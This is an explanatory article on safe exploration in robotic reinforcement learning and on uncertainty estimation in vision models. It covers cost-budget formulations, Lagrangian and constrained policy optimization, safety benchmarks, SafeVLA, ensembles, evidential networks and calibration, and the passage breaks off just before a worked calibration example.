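# Safe exploration and uncertainty-aware decisions in learned robotic and vision systems

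## The problem and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that later actions receive more reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the machine observes to what it does. Safe exploration is the part of this work that studies how a robot can gather the experience it needs without hurting anyone or wrecking itself. A neighbouring field studies robots and vehicles that use learned models to interpret camera images, and how far a controller should rely on those models' output. In both fields, a machine has to act before anyone knows for certain what the action will do.

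### Why trial and error is dangerous for a machine

In a video game, a bad experiment can at worst lower the score, but in the physical world it can do damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a robot helicopter that may hit the ground if it explores carelessly, and an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration rules ignore such dangers. The epsilon-greedy rule, for instance, occasionally picks an action at random, regardless of its consequences. Amodei and colleagues thought that more sophisticated exploration methods could be worse, because a robot that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random.

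Engineers often write safety rules by hand, such as one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but for a search-and-rescue robot that list may be endless.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides methods into those that change what the learner optimizes, such as its worst result instead of its average one, and those that change how it explores, for example by using a teacher's demonstrations. Control engineers have long used mathematical models of their machines to prove safety properties. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) compares the two traditions. Control theory gives guarantees for the conditions its model covers, while reinforcement learning adapts to conditions nobody modelled, usually without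 guarantees. The survey leaves out perception and assumes that the robot can measure its own state, perhaps with some noise, which is a large assumption for a robot that steers by camera.

### A robot that has to stop in time

One example will serve throughout. A robot drives straight towards a fixed obstacle at speed v and can brake at a constant rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. With braking of 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 1 metre from 2 m/s and 4 metres from 4 m/s.

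Write x for the distance to the obstacle. The safe set, meaning the states from which some available policy can avoid failure indefinitely, consists of every combination of position and speed with

x ≥ v²/(2a).

With 2 m/s² of braking, this condition becomes x ≥ v²/4. A robot 1 metre away and moving at 2 m/s is exactly on the boundary, so it must brake now and will stop just as it touches the obstacle. (If touching counts as a collision, the inequality becomes strict.) A robot 0.8 metres away at the same speed hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

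*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) writes collision avoidance for cars as a fixed minimum distance, which captures this only if the margin is large enough for the highest speed. The terminology also varies. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe set" for the states that the designer permits. If the designer had ruled out only contact, that set would include the doomed robot at 0.8 metres.

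### From camera to motor

A camera-driven robot runs in a loop. A perception model turns the camera's pixels into objects with positions and classes, and a prediction model estimates where those objects will go. The policy, or a planner in its place, chooses a manoeuvre, and a low-level controller turns that choice into motor torque or brake pressure. The robot then moves, which changes what the camera sees next.

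Errors can enter at any of these points and affect the later ones. McAllister, Gal and colleagues concluded in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that designers must judge each component's errors by their ultimate effect. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists typical errors: a detector misplaces or misclassifies an object, a tracker swaps the identities of two objects, or a map contains a feature that does not exist. Suppose the obstacle is 0.9 metres away and the perception model reports 1.2. The braking rule compares 1.2 with the required 1 metre and lets the robot continue at 2 m/s. The robot crashes even though everything downstream of the camera works as designed. If the model had reported "1.2, give or take 0.4", a cautious rule would have braked.

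Amodei and colleagues pointed out that learned models can be both wrong and highly confident on inputs unlike their training data. A safety check that relies on a trained vision model to confirm a clear route may therefore fail without warning.

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) traced how such an error affected the driving. They ran the same planner with forecasts from each of two prediction models, Trajectron++ and HAICU. Unlike Trajectron++, HAICU can also use class probabilities, for example 70% car and 30% cyclist. Around each forecast position, the planner drew a keep-out region large enough to contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability. In one scene, Trajectron++ did not predict that a trailing vehicle might turn right, so the planner put its keep-out regions in the wrong places and left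 the dangerous direction uncovered.

In closed-loop simulation, where each manoeuvre affects what happens next, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU's 8-second forecasts and 0.55 with Trajectron++'s. HAICU's predicted positions had larger errors, but Shah and colleagues attribute the planner's better score to the higher quality of HAICU's probability distributions. The result doesn't show how much passing along class probabilities helps, because the driving benchmark supplied none.

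Some errors are harmless. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes that an uncertainty is relevant to a decision if resolving it would change the plan. The robot moving at 2 m/s would follow the same plan whether the obstacle is 10 or 12 metres away, but its plan would change depending on whether the obstacle is 0.9 or 1.1 metres away.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A detector trained without images of glass doors may classify one as open space, and adding such images to the training data would fix much of that. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the observation itself. At dusk, a distant pallet may cover only a dozen blurred pixels. Training on more dusk photographs from the same camera will not recover the pallet's exact distance, though a better sensor might.

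*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise links some ambiguity to sensor noise, limited range and low resolution, and describes uncertainty that shrinks with better data and exposure to more varied scenes. García and Fernández made a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, between a system's inherent randomness and ignorance of its parameters. The two kinds of uncertainty also need different remedies. If the distance reading is noisy by 0.2 metres, the robot can keep 0.2 metres of extra room, but this doesn't help with the glass door, because the detector reports no object to keep away from. Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement suggests missing knowledge, are meant to address this second, epistemic kind.

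### Markov decision processes, with and without a budget

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the stopping robot, the state is the pair (x, v), the actions are degrees of braking and acceleration, P is the physics including any random slip of the wheels, and the reward could be metres of progress. Writing u for an action, since a already stands for braking, the learner looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected return

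J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, uₜ) ].

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a safety budget d, the most expected cost that a policy may accumulate in an episode. The task becomes:

maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ d.

In a simple example from *ActSafe* (2024), a robot earns reward for getting nearer to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision.

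Subtracting a penalty for each collision from the reward would be simpler, but someone would then have to decide how many metres of progress offset one collision. Mestres and colleagues tested a safety penalty in simulation with a humanoid robot learning to squat. An ordinary learner with the penalty matched their constrained method when the penalty weight was right, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand.

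### Three meanings of "safe"

The CMDP budget is one of several ways researchers formalize safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, and three of them show most of the differences that matter here.

| Meaning | Condition | For the stopping robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost within a budget | E[total cost] ≤ d | On average, at most d time steps per run outside the safe set |
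| Failure probability below a level | P(any failure during the run) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of runs ever leave the safe set |
| No violation in any state | c(sₜ, uₜ) = 0 at every step, with probability 1 | x ≥ v²/(2a) at every step of every run |

Two policies with the same expected cost can have very different probabilities of failure. For example, suppose runs last 100 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 1. One policy spends exactly one step outside the safe set in every run. Another stays inside it in 99 runs out of 100 and spends the whole of the remaining run outside. Both have an expected cost of 1 and meet the budget, but the first has a 100% probability of failure and the second 1%.

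A tight enough budget can still enforce a limit on the failure probability. The chance of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the formulations. Capping the expected number at 0.01 keeps the failure probability at or below 1%. This cap is stricter than necessary, since it would reject the policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in 1% of runs and none in the rest.

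Discounting weakens the link between a limit on cumulative cost and the probability of failure. Mestres and colleagues derived a formula for how much, and the effect is large in long episodes. With 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a nominal 1% limit guarantees only that failures stay below about 30%, unless the designer tightens the limit to compensate. Mestres and colleagues still trained with a cumulative cost because constraining the failure probability directly tended to stall learning.

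It also matters whether a stated probability covers one step or a whole run. Brunke and colleagues' survey defines its probabilistic level of safety for each time step. If a robot satisfies its constraint with probability 99.9% at each step, and the steps are independent, about 39% of its 500-step runs will contain a violation.

Brunke and colleagues put expected-cost constraints at the lowest of their three safety levels, where a method only encourages safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) goes further and treats any positive cost budget as the wrong target when violations are unacceptable. That seems right for a robot near people, but hard constraints, which must hold in every state, are practical only when accurate models are available and conservative behavior is acceptable, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). The same review finds softer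 constraints suitable for simulation and for violations from which the machine can recover. Engineers often enforce hard constraints with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and corrects or replaces unsafe ones.

### Safety during training and after it

Each of these conditions can apply to the finished policy or to every policy the robot tries while learning. García and Fernández's definition of their field covers either case, with constraints that hold during "the learning and/or deployment processes". Safe exploration requires both. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged and may break the constraint before then. They instead require J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n, where πₙ is the policy used in that episode. This still bounds only an expectation,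 so a single unlucky episode can exceed the budget.

A policy that performs well after training can still have caused damage while it was learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a way to measure this, the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. Where the training happens matters at least as much. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid and drone policies in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing, and ran only the trained policies on hardware. Vignola and colleagues also let a real robot learn online, where every violation happens on the physical robot.

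No algorithm can keep a robot safe during training without some prior information or assumptions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) concedes that a robot learning purely online must fail a few times if its only sign of danger is a signal that arrives after it has failed. More generally, Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics.

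Suppose the stopping robot's safety guarantee relies on every floor allowing at least 1 m/s² of braking. At 2 m/s, the robot then starts to brake 2 metres from an obstacle. If it stops after 1 metre, it has learned without risking a collision that this floor allows 2 m/s², and it can brake later next time. On a polished patch that allows only 0.5 m/s², it would need 4 metres to stop, so the guarantee would not hold even on the first trial.

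## Constrained reinforcement learning: training to a cost budget

The stopping robot's guarantee depended on an assumption about the floor, but most algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning make no such assumption. They let the robot act, add up the cost it incurs, and adjust the policy until the expected cost fits the budget. This works even for very large neural networks, but the robot has to incur some cost before the algorithm can respond.

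### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods are the most common approach. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), they dominate safe reinforcement learning among methods that do without a model of the environment. They set a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost and combine reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

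Here J is the expected return, J_c the expected cost and d the safety budget. The constrained problem then becomes

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of L(π, λ).

If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so the policy cannot be optimal. If a policy stays within the budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the expected return. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best policy that meets the budget.

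In practice, algorithms swap the order. They look for the best policy at a given price, and then for the right price. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that both orders give the same answer when the problem is convex or linear, which training a neural network generally is not. The swap is useful because, at a fixed price, what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. Any standard learner can work on it, alternating between two steps:

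- Policy step: θ ← θ + η/(1 + λ) · ∇[J − λJ_c], where θ stands for the network's parameters and η for the size of the step. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a high price from causing huge updates.
- Multiplier step: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α sets how fast the price moves and J_c is an estimate from recent episodes.

*SGPC* (2026) describes the version for learners that reuse old experience. This version trains two extra networks, called critics, to predict an action's future reward and cost. The policy update then favours actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, using the current penalty weight on cost.

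Suppose the stopping robot earns 1 point per metre, its budget is 0.1 collisions per episode, and α is 10. If the current policy averages 0.5 collisions, λ rises by 4, so the next policy step subtracts 4 more points for each collision than before. If the average later drops to 0.05, λ falls by 0.5. Because λ adjusts during training, nobody has to guess the right penalty beforehand, and a bad guess can make training fail. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties. A penalty of 1 produced policies with massive costs, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

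### Why the cost swings around the budget

The multiplier step adds up past violations, so the penalty λ always lags behind the cost. Suppose that a penalty of 20 metres per collision would hold the robot at exactly its budget of 0.1 collisions per episode. While λ climbs from zero, the robot learns to drive faster, and by the time λ reaches 20 the robot has 0.5 collisions per episode. This is still far over the budget, so λ keeps rising and may be at 35 when the robot gets down to 0.1 collisions. At that penalty the policy becomes even more cautious, and the robot starts to creep. λ then falls, eventually below 20, the robot speeds up again, and the cycle repeats.

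Control engineers know this pattern from integral control, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced it to an equation that Platt and Barr had analysed in 1988. Write x for the policy's parameters and g(x) for the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. In the simplest case, where the cost must equal the budget exactly, the two steps together give

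ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0.

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget, and the matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, acts as the friction. With little friction, the policy overshoots many times before it settles.

A larger α makes the swings shorter and smaller. In Stooke and colleagues' simulations, however, a very large one threw the price from one extreme to the other, and the robots earned less reward. Their remedy adds two terms to the price:

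λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I · [sum of past violations] + K_D · [latest rise in J_c]).

The K_P term depends on the current violation, so it drops as soon as the cost does. The K_D term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding the K_P term alone removed the swings and kept the reward high.

Stooke and colleagues point out, however, that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so a robot may try many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. The problem gets worse when the constraint must hold in every state and a network has to supply a separate multiplier for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks oscillate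 more than a single multiplier, and adds a quadratic penalty on violations to stabilize them.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to come close to meeting the constraint. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), collects data with the current policy πₖ and then looks for the new policy π with the highest estimated reward, subject to two conditions:

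J_c(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, u)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The cost advantage A_c(s, u) is the extra future cost of taking action u in state s instead of following πₖ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The second condition keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the current policy, because the cost estimate uses the states that πₖ visits, and a very different policy would visit others. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, such estimates have the correct value and slope at the current policy, so they are most accurate for small changes.

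Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the new policy can exceed the budget:

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. This limit can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the excess is 140, yet a robot that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would reach a discounted total of only 100. In that case the theorem rules out nothing.

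The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves the problem exactly and knows the true expectations. If the current policy is within the budget, a solution always exists, but if it is over the budget, the trust region may contain no policy that satisfies the cost condition. The practical algorithm estimates these expectations from sampled episodes and replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations. It then shortens the step until the new policy satisfies the constraint on the sampled data. When it finds no acceptable policy, it takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

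In simulations, CPO held the cost close to the limit through most of training. A Lagrangian learner usually met the limit by the end but often exceeded it earlier. On one task, it stayed roughly within the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, at about iteration 350, and then the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. CPO avoids this lag because it calculates a new multiplier at every update.

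### Benchmarks for safety during training

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a common set of tests to measure progress towards robots that respect constraints while they train. In its 18 simulated environments, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box on a floor with hazards. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a route. Touching a hazard adds cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down, so a policy trained only for reward will often drive it straight through.

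In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed measuring the final policy's reward, its cost, and the cost rate during training for these tasks. They were surprised that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. A likely reason, given by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Safety-Gymnasium*, is that CPO's approximations occasionally lead to bad updates.

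Ji and colleagues' benchmark extends Safety Gym with more robots, speed limits and tasks in which the robot's only input is camera images. Its obstacles include fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. They used it to compare 16 algorithms in 54 environments. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark built on Safety Gym.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for setting the multiplier: the standard rule, Stooke and colleagues' PID rule, and a new rule based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The ADRC rule estimates how much the policy's continued learning is raising or lowering the cost, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. The table gives the share of training in which the cost still exceeded the limit, for two common learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on two simulated tasks.

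| Learner and multiplier rule | Car pushing a box | Racecar reaching goals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard | 68% | 81% |
| PPO, PID | 62% | 72% |
| PPO, ADRC | 42% | 47% |
| TRPO, standard | 55% | 64% |
| TRPO, PID | 45% | 49% |
| TRPO, ADRC | 29% | 34% |

The best combination was still over the limit for about a third of training. This is partly deliberate because the ADRC rule starts with a loose budget near the robot's current cost and tightens it gradually. Results also varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 19 percentage points for PPO with the standard rule. In a separate test of trained policies on a swimming robot, violation rates were 12% to 14% with ADRC and 28% to 38% with PID.

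### What a budget permits

A "violation" in these benchmarks means exceeding a budget that already allows some contact with hazards, so a learner that never exceeded the budget could still do a lot of damage. With a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode, a robot that used its full budget throughout 10,000 training episodes would collide about 1,000 times without a violation.

Shrinking the budget helps only up to a point, because collisions become too rare to learn from or measure easily. The designer would need a budget of 0.0001 to expect a single collision in those 10,000 episodes. If the algorithm updated the policy after every 100 episodes, only about one update in 100 would have a collision to learn from. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 collision-free episodes, three times as many as in all of training. The multiplier step alone can't produce the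 self-driving car described in OpenAI's announcement of Safety Gym, which learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Policies with the same expected cost can also differ in how severe their failures are. Suppose a scrape has a cost of 1 and a serious injury a cost of 100. One policy scrapes something in 10% of episodes, and another seriously injures someone in 0.1%. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per episode, but over 10,000 episodes the first causes 1,000 scrapes and the second 10 serious injuries. If the designer had given every incident a cost of 1, the second policy's expected cost would be 100 times lower than the first's, making it look safer.

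Ray and colleagues mention constraints on quantities other than the average cost. One limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 1%. This is 1 for the policy that scrapes things and 10 for the policy that injures people, because one in ten of the second policy's worst episodes costs 100. A limit of 2 would therefore reject only the dangerous policy. Estimating this quantity still requires examples of the rare events, so the constraint does not make learning from them any less harmful.

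### SafeVLA: a budget for household robots

The largest of these experiments applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began with SPOC, a model trained to imitate expert demonstrations in simulated homes. They compared their training method with FLaRe, which improves the same starting model by reinforcement learning but rewards only task success.

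To turn safety rules into costs, they wrote five tests that the simulator could check automatically:

- **Corners:** the robot collides or gets stuck in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
- **Fragile collections:** it knocks over or damages nearby objects while handling its target.
- **Critical points:** it disturbs an unstable object, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. The simulator finds such objects by giving each one a tiny push and checking whether it moves.
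- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous, such as an active stovetop or a gas canister.

A corner or dangerous-equipment violation adds a cost of 1 at each step where it happens. The other three types of violation depend on a sequence of events, and the cost of 1 is added at the last step of the sequence. The robot trained in 150,000 simulated indoor scenes, filled from a library of 800,000 3D objects. Its three tasks were finding an object, picking up an object in front of it, and fetching an object, which combines the first two. Each episode lasted at most 600 steps.

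Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost at the end of its training, about 2.3 per episode for finding objects. They used PPO to train the policy, alternating policy and multiplier steps as described above. The table gives the success rate and average cost per episode in homes the robot had not seen in training.

| Policy | Finding an object | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
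| SafeVLA | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.928 / 0.37 | 0.637 / 8.08 |
| FLaRe | 0.822 / 12.36 | 0.912 / 7.08 | 0.605 / 43.36 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 0.750 / 4.76 | 0.918 / 7.50 | 0.450 / 18.19 |
| SPOC, before reinforcement learning | 0.430 / 13.50 | 0.860 / 10.29 | 0.140 / 13.97 |

SafeVLA's total cost across the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often on each. On fetching, FLaRe's reinforcement learning, which had no cost constraint, raised the success rate from 0.14 to 0.605 and tripled the cost.

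Training in dangerous scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model in simple one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard, its cost for finding objects rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell to 0.645. The multiplier rule made less difference. The PID rule gave a cost of 1.64 for finding objects and 8.29 for fetching, close to the standard rule's costs.

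SafeVLA also did little damage when it failed. On tasks designed to be nearly impossible, its average cost was 2.20, against 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things while making no progress. Zhang and colleagues report that no SafeVLA run in their main comparison had a cost above 10, but this probably applies only to finding objects, since the average for fetching was 8.08. In unfamiliar surroundings, with the colours of walls, floors and doors changed, the fetching cost nearly doubled to 15.34, well above 20% of FLaRe's.

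Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA and FLaRe against five new safety rules that GPT-4 had proposed after analysing unsafe runs. SafeVLA's cost was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. They present this as evidence that SafeVLA learned a general sense of safety, but the original five tests already caught more than 95% of the violations that the new rules flagged, so the new rules mostly counted the same accidents again.

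The remaining cost is far from zero. A robot that averages eight violations per attempt to fetch an object would not be acceptable in most homes, even if many of them are repeated bumps against the same door. The costs also do not reflect severity, so a light knock against a wall can count as much as touching a hot stove.

Training involved many more violations. For finding objects, it took 15 million steps, or at least 25,000 episodes. Even if every episode had been as safe as the final policy's, training would have produced about 46,000 violations, and the cost was over the budget for roughly the first million steps. All of this training took place in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot for a picking-up task and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They give no success rate or violation count for this test, and a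 separate model first converted the camera images into object positions, so the policy avoided much of the difficulty of interpreting real images.

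## How models estimate their own uncertainty

Constrained training reduces the average harm from a policy's mistakes, but the trained policy does not signal when the robot meets something unfamiliar. For that, the robot also needs a numerical estimate of how reliable its current prediction is.

Most image classifiers already output something that looks like an uncertainty estimate. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A network whose only classes are "wall", "person" and "open floor" has to divide all the probability among these three, even when the camera shows a glass door. Training pushes the probabilities towards the right answers on images like those in the training set, but leaves them largely unconstrained on other images.

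### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a quantity at a new input from the training inputs that resemble it, and also gives a variance for the prediction. The user chooses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length ℓ. With training inputs Z, the variance at a new input z is

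u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z),

where K contains the similarity of every pair of training inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ is the assumed noise in the training data. With a single training input and λ = 0.01, the variance is about 0.01 at that input, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. The formula contains no labels. It depends only on where the training data lie, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

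Exact Gaussian process calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of training inputs, so doubling the data makes them eight times slower. Comparing raw pixels is also a poor way to measure similarity, since photographs of the same corridor at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel. Engineers therefore usually apply the Gaussian process to a latent, a network's compressed representation of an image. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes one such design, SNGP, which replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the other layers so that very different images keep very different latents.

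### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network processes every image. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but they may disagree elsewhere.

For a quantity such as distance, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric variance, and the variance of the means is the epistemic variance. Suppose two networks put an obstacle at 0.9 and 1.5 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The aleatoric variance is 0.01 and the epistemic variance is 0.09, so the combined estimate is 1.2 metres with a standard deviation of about 0.3 metres. The robot from the first section, which needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, should brake because the obstacle may be less than 1 metre away.

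An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much training, memory and computation as one network, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five. The usual explanation is that ensembles work because training from different starting points leads to distinct solutions, which fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on other data.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same image through the network several times and takes the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. This needs no extra training, but all the answers come from variations of one trained network, so the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training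 data. In an example from *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a dropout network trained on handwritten digits assigned very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing.

BatchEnsemble tries to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs by giving all members the same weights plus small individual adjustments. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that the members were nearly identical. When models trained on ten classes of small photographs were tested on pictures of house numbers, the disagreement among members was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for a true ensemble.

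### Evidential networks and distance scores

An evidential network needs only one pass. For each of K classes, it outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ. With S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the epistemic uncertainty is K/S. With three classes and no evidence for any of them, each has probability one third and the uncertainty is 1. If each has 30 units of evidence, the probabilities are still one third, but the uncertainty is only 3/93, or about 0.03. The first output is appropriate for an object unlike anything in the training data, and the second is appropriate for an ambiguous image of a familiar kind.

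It is hard to train an evidential network to output little evidence for images unlike those it has seen. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident on inputs far from their training data, and their results depend strongly on a term in the training objective that limits the evidence. Prior networks, a variant, are also trained on unfamiliar images, which helps if these resemble what the robot will encounter.

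Distance and density scores compare a new image's latent with those of the training images. DUQ measures the distance to the nearest class centre, while DDU fits a probability distribution to the training latents and checks how likely the new latent is under it. Both fail if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same latent. For example, if a glass door has the same latent as open floor in the training images, its distance from the training data is zero. A Gaussian process that works on latents has the same weakness.

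The table gives Gillis and Trappenberg's figures for each method's computational requirements relative to a single network, and their ratings of how well it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The ratings are rough because the underlying studies used different networks and datasets.

| Estimator | Training cost | Cost per prediction | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process output layer (SNGP) | 1×, plus constraints on the layers | 1× | Medium to high |
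| Deep ensemble of M networks | M× | M× | High |
| Monte Carlo dropout with S passes | 1× | S× | Medium |
| Evidential networks and variants | 1× | 1× | Medium to high |
| Distance and density scores | 1×, plus fitting | 1× | High |

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

For class labels, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, which is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes have a 50% chance each. Write pₘ for the probabilities from network m and p̄ for their average over the ensemble. Then

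H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the networks' average individual uncertainty, which counts as aleatoric. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information, which comes from the networks' disagreement and counts as epistemic. The table shows this calculation for two networks that judge whether an obstacle blocks the path.

| Network 1: obstacle | Network 2: obstacle | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
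|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The first two rows have the same total, but only the disagreement in the first row is likely to shrink with more training images. If the obstacle in the third row is a glass door, both networks are wrong, and their outputs don't indicate the error.

### Boxes, depth maps and segmentation

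A segmentation network labels every pixel, so the entropy formula gives a map of uncertainty over the whole image. The variance split gives a similar map for a depth network, which estimates a distance for every pixel. Averaging such a map into one number can hide high uncertainty about a small obstacle, which may cover only 1% of the image. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be wrong together, so a thousand pixels that all show open space through a glass door are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand.

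For each object, a detector predicts class probabilities and the four coordinates of a bounding box. An ensemble has to match up the boxes from its different networks before it can compare them. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small extra network to estimate the margin of error for each coordinate from features such as the detector's confidence and the box's size. The method then scales these margins by conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from held-out data. On three image collections, its intervals were 46% to 54% narrower than those from a standard method, and about 90% of them still contained the true value.

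When a detector misses an object, it produces no box for it and therefore no margin of error. Depth and segmentation maps at least have a value at every pixel, though the model may be confident in a wrong value.

### Calibration error

Confidence is calibrated if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The standard measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

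ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

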